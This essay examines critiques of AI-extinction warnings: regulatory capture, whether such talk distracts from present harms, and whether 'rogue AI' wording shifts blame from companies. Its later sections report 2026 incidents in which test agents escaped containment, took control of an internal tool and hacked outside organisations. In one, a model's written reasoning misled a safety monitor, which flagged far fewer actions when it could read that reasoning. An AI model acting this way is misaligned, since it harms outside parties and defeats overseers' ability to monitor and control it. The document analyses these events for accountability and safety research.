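On 23 September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman told the council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that these should go through governments and democratic processes. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026) describes Altman and Amodei as asking for government intervention instead of self-regulation, against President Trump's position.

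Six days later Amodei and Brockman signed a self-regulation agreement at the White House, as did Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai of Google. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to introduce "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess them, and set up a board committee at each company to read the results. Some were already doing these things or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint about ten people to oversee it. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

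Gebru calls the accord regulatory capture. She was right that it was self-regulation, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, a neutral news report by Duball, describes it that way too. Whether it is against the public interest depends on what would have happened without it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

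Wei and colleagues' other condition, that the industry caused the outcome, is harder to meet. Earlier on the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and rejected calls for guardrails. He did not need warnings about AI to prefer voluntary standards, and the executives who had frightened the Security Council had asked for something stronger. They may have signed because nothing stronger was on offer. Amodei said at the White House that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". But the executives could have refused to sign, and their signatures made a voluntary scheme look like a serious response to a danger to humanity.

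The accord does not release anyone from existing law, so a person harmed by an AI product can still sue its maker. Gebru's worry makes more sense as a prediction that senators who don't want to vote for a future liability bill could point to the accord instead. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, share her preference for using existing laws. They also suggest that the real reason Anthropic and OpenAI talk of slowing down could be how fast they spend money. If so, the benefit would be more like that of a cartel than that of regulatory capture, because an agreement to slow down would let every company spend less without falling behind the others.

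The day before the signing, the computer scientist Talia Ringer objected to the executives' campaign in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (Ringer, 2026). Ringer starts from a declaration by 27 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. They complained that AI companies use famous open problems to show off their products and rush out results in ways that harm the mathematics community. Ringer argues that people made those decisions, and that talk of machines disempowering humanity lets companies "launder responsibility" for them. Anyone who accepts this argument will want laws about what companies do, and will distrust a law based mainly on what a model can do. In practice the two overlap, since SB 53 applies only to powerful models but regulates the conduct of the companies that make them.

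### Asking for rules and fighting them

People who defend the warnings think the record refutes the charge of regulatory capture. Alexander calls regulatory capture the most popular of the cynical stories about AI safety, and says it is clearly false. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written by a supporter of the bill, says that opponents called the bill a Trojan horse for the big AI companies, and that three of the biggest proved them "exactly wrong" by opposing it. The reasoning is that companies know best how a rule would affect their profits, so if they fight it, they probably expect to lose by it.

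This is a good argument against the idea that SB 1047 was a plot to protect the leading companies, but it is weaker on licences. *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker* concedes that a licensing system might favour established firms, but points out that SB 1047 relied on liability, which no firm wants more of. A company could sincerely oppose that bill and still have welcomed a licensing system. The argument is weaker still against Gebru, because she accuses the companies of avoiding binding law and would have predicted their opposition to SB 1047.

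Critics add that an executive can gain goodwill by talking about a distant danger while his lobbyists oppose a current bill. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the warnings a "misdirection play" by chief executives who do not want to regulate themselves or be regulated by governments. He notes that they usually ask for national or even global rules, which are very hard to achieve, when they could immediately impose stricter standards on their own companies. Amodei had called for a slowdown four days earlier, and Barrett told him to "just do it". Amba Kak, who helps to run the AI Now Institute, offers a less sinister explanation in the institute's *AI Giants Go on Charm Offensive to Avert Public Backlash*. She says the public is now too worried for companies to oppose every rule, so they try to put themselves "in the driver's seat".

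One merit of Barrett's challenge is that we can check whether a company has met it. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting, and Anthropic followed in November with a six-week training delay. Both steps were small, but they were the kind he had asked for. His theory fits OpenAI's record on legislation much better than Anthropic's. OpenAI asked for licensing only before anyone had drafted a licensing scheme, while Anthropic has endorsed a binding law and paid to help elect people who want more such laws.

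If the warnings were meant to prevent binding law, they were also a poor way to do it. The people who took the extinction statement most seriously later helped write SB 1047, and the companies spent months fighting a bill that their own leaders' words had made easier to defend. Meta and Nvidia avoided this problem because they hadn't issued warnings. The goodwill may still have been worth more to OpenAI than the trouble, but to show that, critics would need an example of a legislator who dropped a bill because an executive seemed concerned.

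The signatories of the White House accord accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The companies have already agreed to take these steps, so a law requiring them would change little for the signatories unless they meant to stop. If a member of Congress introduces such a bill and companies lobby against it, their opposition will support Barrett's argument.

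## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Critics argue that when journalists and senators spend time on machines that might one day kill everyone, they have less time for people whom existing machines have already hurt. This is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Nature's editors made this claim in June 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Some people who sell AI have made it too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. Regulators had pursued Meta over privacy for years, so if talk of extinction protects companies from questions about present harms, Clegg was arguing against something that would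 have helped Meta.

The hypothesis could be true of institutions but not of individuals. People who read about extinction might still care as much about biased hiring software, while foundations, newspapers and legislatures shift their grants, reporters and hearings to the new subject. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that both are affected: funding and policymakers' attention go to rules that nobody can design until the feared machine exists, and the public learns to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting an apocalypse. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema, suggests that this might happen because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing.

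### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction draws individuals' attention away from present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

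Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each study into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in how dramatic they were.

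Participants then rated various harms. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up several things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely a harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

The table shows the change in average rating among people who read the extinction headlines. The adjusted P-value, in brackets, indicates how likely a change that large would be by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

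| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

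The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, although the evidence was weaker when Study 3 repeated that question on a ten-point scale. Ratings of present harms rose in five of the six comparisons in the table, though only the rise in Study 1 was clear enough to rule out chance. They should have fallen if concern about extinction displaced concern about present harms. A frightening story about AI may make people more suspicious of AI in general.

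The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which the distraction hypothesis predicts. It would be strong evidence on its own, but Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and that many tests at the usual threshold would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the P-value was 0.051, just above the usual but arbitrary threshold of 0.05. Study 3 had more participants and found no drop, but it included no British participants and asked everyone to rate every statement, whereas people in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind. The drop may have been due to chance, or it may have been a real effect that appears only in Britain or only when people don't see the harms side by side.

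Another result makes the impact ratings hard to interpret. Participants in Study 3 thought existential harms were less likely than present ones but gave both roughly equal scores for impact. It is hard to believe that people think job losses would be as bad as human extinction. They may have used the top of the scale for anything serious, in which case the question could detect little difference between serious harms.

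### The argument premise by premise

The claim about institutions is harder to test, partly because critics have seldom spelled it out. Swoboda and colleagues, most of whom are philosophers, reconstructed it from articles and interviews, including remarks by Gebru. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of policy while they argue for self-regulation, it leads AI companies to frame that discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
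2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

If both premises are true, it follows that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. For each effect in the first premise, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They accept that investment rose, since funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but attribute this to money and power the executives already had. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, but by playing down the danger.

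They see little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive was apologising for a present problem, after the company's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures and was taken offline. They also argue that frightening people about future AI would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people want rules now. As evidence that politicians have not been distracted from present harms, they cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and Governor Newsom's deepfake laws and veto of SB 1047.

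They object to the second premise on the grounds that one subject can gain attention without another losing it. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might want a company to work on cleaning up its training data, which someone worried about an AI takeover might consider useless.

The objection about investment is convincing, because ChatGPT is an obvious common cause. The political examples are now out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the month the paper appeared, and Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk that September. Neither event supports the distraction hypothesis, since Trump did not revoke the order to focus on extinction, but they show how quickly a list of current laws can become outdated as evidence. The doubt about companies' framing has held up even less well, since by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and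 Anthropic were describing future dangers to the UN Security Council.

The reconstruction also requires critics to prove too much, because it combines four effects in a single premise. Someone who thinks politicians are distracted doesn't need to show that investors are too. Risto Uuk, the paper's second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Readers can check his reasoning, so his employer matters less than it would if they had to take his word for it, but it may have influenced which versions of the argument seemed worth reconstructing.

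### Laws, searches, grants and news

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on Erich Grunewald's late 2023 check for evidence that present harms have not lost attention. Grunewald works on AI governance and places himself closer to the people who worry about extinction. He had noticed that both sides stated their views on the distraction hypothesis very confidently, though hardly anyone had looked at data.

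Grunewald found that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed both extinction risks and present harms, and that members of Congress had introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Grunewald counted the summit as some evidence that concern about extinction crowds out attention to present harms, but gave it less weight than the order because an international meeting has good reason to discuss global risks.

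He also compared Google searches before and after the spring of 2023, when extinction was suddenly in the news, and found that interest in algorithmic bias and AI ethics had grown. He then estimated how searches about extinction affected searches about other subjects, controlling for overall interest in AI. When searches about extinction were one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies) higher, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, were 0.3 standard deviations higher and searches about copyright were 0.3 lower. For most subjects he could not distinguish the effect from zero. His method assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which he admits is unrealistic.

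Grants made in 2023 rule out any immediate collapse in funding for work on present harms, including Gebru's. The Ford Foundation gave her institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, less than three months after the extinction statement. The second grant raised Ford's annual support for DAIR from about $330,000 to $550,000. Ford's annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League nearly quadrupled between grants made in the same two years. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings.

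Data on news coverage extend about a year further. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles describing effects of AI and to summarise the harmful effects. They then sorted the resulting 47,731 summaries into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal rights, unsafe content and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

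Newspapers as a whole were not preoccupied with extinction, at least until late 2024, though they gave it more coverage than environmental damage, one of the harms Gebru and her co-authors warned about in the Stochastic Parrots paper. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a six-country study by the same researchers, can't be used to confirm this neglect because it combines environmental and socioeconomic risks in one category. That category was the most covered overall. Among American outlets, those on the left emphasised it most, while those on the right gave most attention to people who misuse AI.

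Both studies missed many paywalled articles. Both also average over nearly three years, including more than a year before the pause letter, so a change in the spring of 2023 might not show up. The data end almost two years before Coxon resigned from Anthropic and a much larger wave of alarm began.

### What could test the claim about institutions

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, calls the distraction hypothesis contested. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but says the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In support of the hypothesis, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

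A headline experiment can't settle whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, because participants can give every danger the highest rating. A committee with places for only four witnesses has to choose whom to invite. Hoes and Gilardi did include a ranking question in Studies 1 and 2, which forces more of a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Their participants also read five headlines once, after a year in which extinction had often been in the news. Even the control group had probably seen such stories, so the experiment measured the effect of a little more exposure.

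Grunewald's figures have a different weakness, which is that growth does not rule out distraction. In an invented example, two similar foundations each spend $10 million a year on present harms. The board of one becomes interested in extinction, and its spending on present harms rises to $14 million over the next few years. The other board never takes up the subject, and its spending rises to $20 million. A critic who looked only at the first foundation would see an increase of $4 million and conclude that nothing had gone wrong. Economists would compare the two increases:

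effect = (14 − 10) − (20 − 10) = −6

By this estimate, interest in extinction reduced funding for work on present harms by $6 million a year. The method, difference-in-differences, works only if the two foundations would otherwise have changed in the same way. A board that becomes interested in extinction may already have been losing interest in discrimination, so researchers would need a case where something unrelated to the board caused its new interest.

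Coxon's resignation might let researchers test whether talk of extinction draws newspapers' attention away from present harms, because it was sudden and editors had not planned for it. Researchers could compare how much each newspaper published about discrimination, surveillance and working conditions before and after 8 September 2026, and check whether newspapers that covered Coxon heavily cut back more than those that didn't. They could also check which stories the coverage of Coxon replaced. If stories about extinction replaced stories about football or interest rates, they did not displace coverage of present harms.

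Researchers could also experiment on institutions by recruiting the people who run them. They could brief grant officers or legislative staff on AI, include a section on extinction in half of the briefings, and ask everyone to divide a fixed budget among real proposals. One proposal could aim to prevent an AI takeover, and others could address false arrests or underpaid data workers. Money given to one proposal would be unavailable to the others, as in an actual foundation.

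### Which danger should come first

Part of this dispute is about priority. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible will regard all the time spent on it as wasted, whether or not it draws attention away from present harms. Grunewald came to think that the two sides should argue about how large the risks are, because if they agreed on that, they would have little left to disagree about.

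*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the day after the extinction statement, accepts that progress in AI may have raised the chance of a rogue system wiping out humanity, but argues that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. It adds that a "rogue human" using AI could do the same kinds of damage long before an AI could do so unaided. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that an ethical critique of AI should begin with the power of the technology giants. They want people to work with the communities AI is already harming rather than focus on "the distant future".

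Both arguments depend on extinction being a long way off, which fewer people assumed by 2026. Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade and Christiano's was for the next three years. If they are right, extinction is urgent as well, so a critic has to dispute their forecasts instead of assuming that extinction is distant. The point about rogue humans still holds, since it is a reason to act early whatever one expects later. But Swoboda and colleagues reply that guarding against human carelessness and malice doesn't justify neglecting research on a takeover, and that such research may be needed to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most.

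In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) attacks the Nature editorial on grounds of risk management. He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure in one launch out of 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion, Price suggests that the risk should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in ten million. By that standard, a 1% chance of extinction is 100,000 times too high.

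Price's rule is a good answer to anyone who wants to drop the subject. It is less helpful to a foundation deciding how to spend a million dollars, because it gives no way to weigh a possible catastrophe against a false arrest that has already happened, or to tell whether the money would make any difference to either. Price advises having the same people work on both kinds of risk, because both require competent regulation and decisions made now will limit later choices.

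Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, saw both kinds of risk in one contract. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner considered this unenforceable. He had spent months trying to get Google to accept independent oversight of its military work. He resigned, and that July he published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

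Turner, who later replied to an interview Gebru gave WIRED in September 2026, ranks extinction above autonomous weapons. He thinks the Pentagon contract makes extinction more likely too. One of the best ways to catch an AI system deceiving its operators is to read the reasoning it writes as it works. He argues that nobody with the right training will be doing that by default in an isolated military data centre. A rogue system there would have access to powerful people and infrastructure, with little supervision. Independent oversight of military AI would therefore have served Gebru's concerns as well as his.

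Turner's essay also gives Gebru's side some support. While campaigning against the contract, he asked for help from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of extinction and both signed a 2025 call for international limits on autonomous weapons. By his account, the only prominent person he approached who took visible action was Jeff Dean, the executive who had told Google's staff in 2020 that Gebru's paper was below standard. If Turner is right, some of the best-known people who warn about extinction did little about a present harm that they had publicly opposed. He suspects, though, that they were partly afraid of the Trump administration, and he doesn't blame their interest in extinction. The administration would have been just as frightening to scientists who had never thought about superintelligence.

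## Whether calling AI an agent shifts blame from its makers

Gebru mocked the complaint that "our models went rogue" in her WIRED interview of September 2026, to which Turner replied. "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked, in a passage that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon. She said that when a bridge falls down, people ask who built it to be so flimsy, and nobody analyses whether it was ethical or sentient. She added that builders need permits.

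Gebru applied her 2023 argument about machines and agency to accidents, saying that words such as "rogue" make a company's negligence look like the act of a machine.

A recent example was the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer, which happened while the companies were testing how well their models could hack. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) said that OpenAI's technology "has a mind of its own". Gebru gave her own explanation in an interview with the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). She said that OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit weaknesses in software, and that the models did what they had learned to do when they were tested. If the researchers had isolated the test properly, she argued, the models would never have reached the internet.

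### What OpenAI's staff knew

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of this criticism in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They use OpenAI's disclosures to reconstruct the nine weeks around its models' attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Staff saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Did not shut anything down |
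| 27 June | An alert led researchers to agents that were using an internal tool as a message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Another alert showed that agents had gained administrator control of that tool | Made partial fixes, then resumed the tests |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face | Confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July |
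| 23–29 July | The company closed down the experiment | Shut down the research models, then found one still running on the last day |

Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with these decisions, and warn that starting with the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it". Their table of missed chances is damaging to OpenAI whatever the agents are called, because people saw the warnings and chose to restart the tests.

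The journalist Higgins (2026) goes further in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, arguing that AI can't take independent actions and that companies call agents rogue for doing things that were unexpected but not restricted. He was writing mainly about later disclosures that OpenAI's agents had got into government databases. His description doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had confined the agents to an isolated environment and they got out by exploiting a flaw it did not know about, according to Farrell (2026) in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*.

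The bridge comparison is weakest here, because a bridge, unlike the software, does not search for weaknesses. But this difference hardly excuses OpenAI, since a company that trains software to find weaknesses has more reason than anyone to expect it to find some.

### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic has explained its own incidents twice, and its first explanation was close to Gebru's. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, they did have access, and they attacked three real organisations. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure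 than to an alignment failure.

Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident. The company still considered the misconfigured test the immediate cause and believed that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all the incidents. But it now thought the models had also disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real.

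In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly during the task that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic had taken this at face value. Its researchers later reran the model from several points in the record, changing the evidence it saw each time. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the task, were much more likely to classify it as real. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". It uses "recklessness" for a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

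These terms make the program sound like a person, which Gebru objects to, but the findings don't depend on them. Instead of "biased reasoning", one can say that the program classified the same evidence differently partway through a task. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, treating the company as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

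The critics' explanation accounts for how a test came to harm outsiders, but not for why some models did much more damage than others in the same conditions. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. The exact rates mean little, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models wrote, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Still, the differences between models are a reason to examine how they were built as well as how they were tested. A faulty barrier also can't explain a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model then took unauthorised actions.

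Anthropic's account also traces the model's behaviour to a decision by its own staff. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that were impossible to do legitimately, in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Staff found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The company found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but is now "reasonably confident" that leaving those tasks out was a mistake. It also admits that it had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models. Asking why the model behaved as it did led Anthropic to a more serious admission than the one in July, when the main fault was a bad network setting.

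The investigation also supports Gebru's warning about treating software as a person. Anthropic uses a second AI system to check records of its models' work for reckless behaviour. This monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning. Both the monitor and Anthropic's staff had been misled by treating the model's text as an honest account.

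Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company under suspicion. It published the record of the Mythos 5 incident and has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. Gebru told 澎湃新闻 that METR isn't independent enough. She said that it gets funding from effective altruists, including Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, and that its staff move in the same social circles as the people they assess. She would rather have experienced cybersecurity specialists examine the companies' security practices. Her request is sensible, but they would be better at finding the security flaw than at working out why one model exploited it and another stopped.

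### Whether the wording changes whom people blame

Gebru's argument assumes that people who read about AI in human terms will blame its makers less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 English speakers in the United States, after excluding people who failed a reading test.

Each participant read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, the programs that choose what Netflix or Amazon shows a customer next. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions, one describing the systems in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. For example, the human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version stated that nobody fully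 understands "the mechanisms behind them". Another 97 participants, included in the total, read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Hou and colleagues called this the Doomsday condition and used it to check whether reading could change anyone's opinions in a single session.

Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible in situations where AI had caused harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also rated statements about loss of control, such as the claim that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The researchers then used the difference-in-differences method, subtracting the change among readers of the plain version from the change among readers of the human-like one.

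They judged the results with Bayes factors, which, unlike P-values, can provide evidence that there is no effect. In this table, "no effect" means the data supported that conclusion, and "unclear" means the data were inconclusive.

| What participants judged | Wording, language models | Wording, recommendation systems | Wording, both combined | Doomsday articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's responsibility | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
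| User's responsibility | Unclear | Unclear | No effect | No effect |
| AI system's own responsibility | Unclear | No effect | No effect | Unclear |
| Humans losing control of AI | Unclear | No effect | No effect | Unclear |

The top row matters most to Gebru's argument and counts against it. People who read that language models think and decide did not become noticeably more willing to excuse the developer. The Doomsday articles didn't have that effect either, although they made people more pessimistic about AI's impact on society and less confident in safety testing. They also led participants to describe a chatbot in more human terms, so warnings of catastrophe may spread the wording Gebru dislikes even if they don't shift the blame.

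The experiment does not closely match the situation she describes. The edited articles were neutral explanations of technology, not accounts of a company's accident with and without the word "rogue". Like Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiment, it measured the effect of only a little extra exposure, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could have an effect their study would miss. A closer test would give people two reports of the Hugging Face attack, one about rogue agents that escaped and the other about test software that OpenAI failed to contain, and ask how much OpenAI should pay.

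Hou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found no overall effect of human-like descriptions on people's trust in AI products. Emily Bender helped conduct that experiment, and she had no obvious reason to want this result, since she is one of the best-known critics of such language.

The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* collects 21 concerns about treating AI as human, ranging from mistaken beliefs about what it can do to effects on institutions. Even ordinary grammar can make AI seem human, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker. The review concludes that people should describe AI systems by the specific abilities they have demonstrated, but it doesn't recommend banning all human-like descriptions. It proposes the term "agentic tool" for software that can pursue goals with some autonomy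 while people set those goals and the conditions of its use.

That term suits the incidents of 2026 because it lets an investigator report that software did something nobody had planned, without suggesting that the software should be held responsible. But the review gathers arguments and earlier studies instead of running a new experiment, so it can't show that better terms would change whom people hold responsible.

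### "The AI did it" in court

The law often makes one party pay for harm another has caused. The keeper of a tiger is generally liable for injuries it causes, even if the keeper was careful, and the tiger's having a will of its own is not a defence. An employer usually has to pay for harm an employee does in the course of the job.

Employers' liability for their employees has an exception for those who go off to pursue their own ends, which may be why "rogue" sounds like an excuse. Unlike a rogue trader whom a bank can blame, a model can't go to prison and has no money, so a court that accepted the same excuse from an AI company might leave the victim with nobody to sue.

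No court is known to have accepted the defence that an AI system, rather than the company behind it, is responsible for the harm it causes. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website's chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains.

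People harmed by AI products mostly rely on two older areas of law. In strict product liability, they have to show that a defect in the product injured them, but not that the company was careless. In negligence, they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes both kinds of claim about ChatGPT, alleging that OpenAI designed it badly and failed to warn users. Companies can reply that a chatbot's answers are a service or a form of expression rather than a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) discusses this question in connection with *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims in that case to proceed in 2025.

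Product liability is a poor fit for the hacking incidents, because the companies were testing the models and had not sold them to the people they harmed. Negligence fits better, but talk of rogue agents could still help a company defend itself against a negligence claim. California's statute leaves defendants free to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and saying "our model went rogue" suggests that nobody could have. OpenAI would find this hard to argue after the alerts of May, June and early July, as would Anthropic, which had published descriptions of similar behaviour in its earlier models.

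Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack will test some of this. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that ABC News calls an AI safety group (*AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026), sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The nonprofit cites the new statute, but that provision concerns harm to the plaintiff, and the agents hacked Hugging Face, not the nonprofit, so the court may decide the case on other grounds. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

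On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit, likening OpenAI's conduct to a public nuisance. He said the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures". He also wrote that its models can deceive and behave maliciously, and evidently saw no conflict between saying this and suing their maker. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the nonprofit accuses OpenAI of failing to rein in hundreds of "rogue AI agents". Both cases against OpenAI get stronger the worse its models' behaviour looks.

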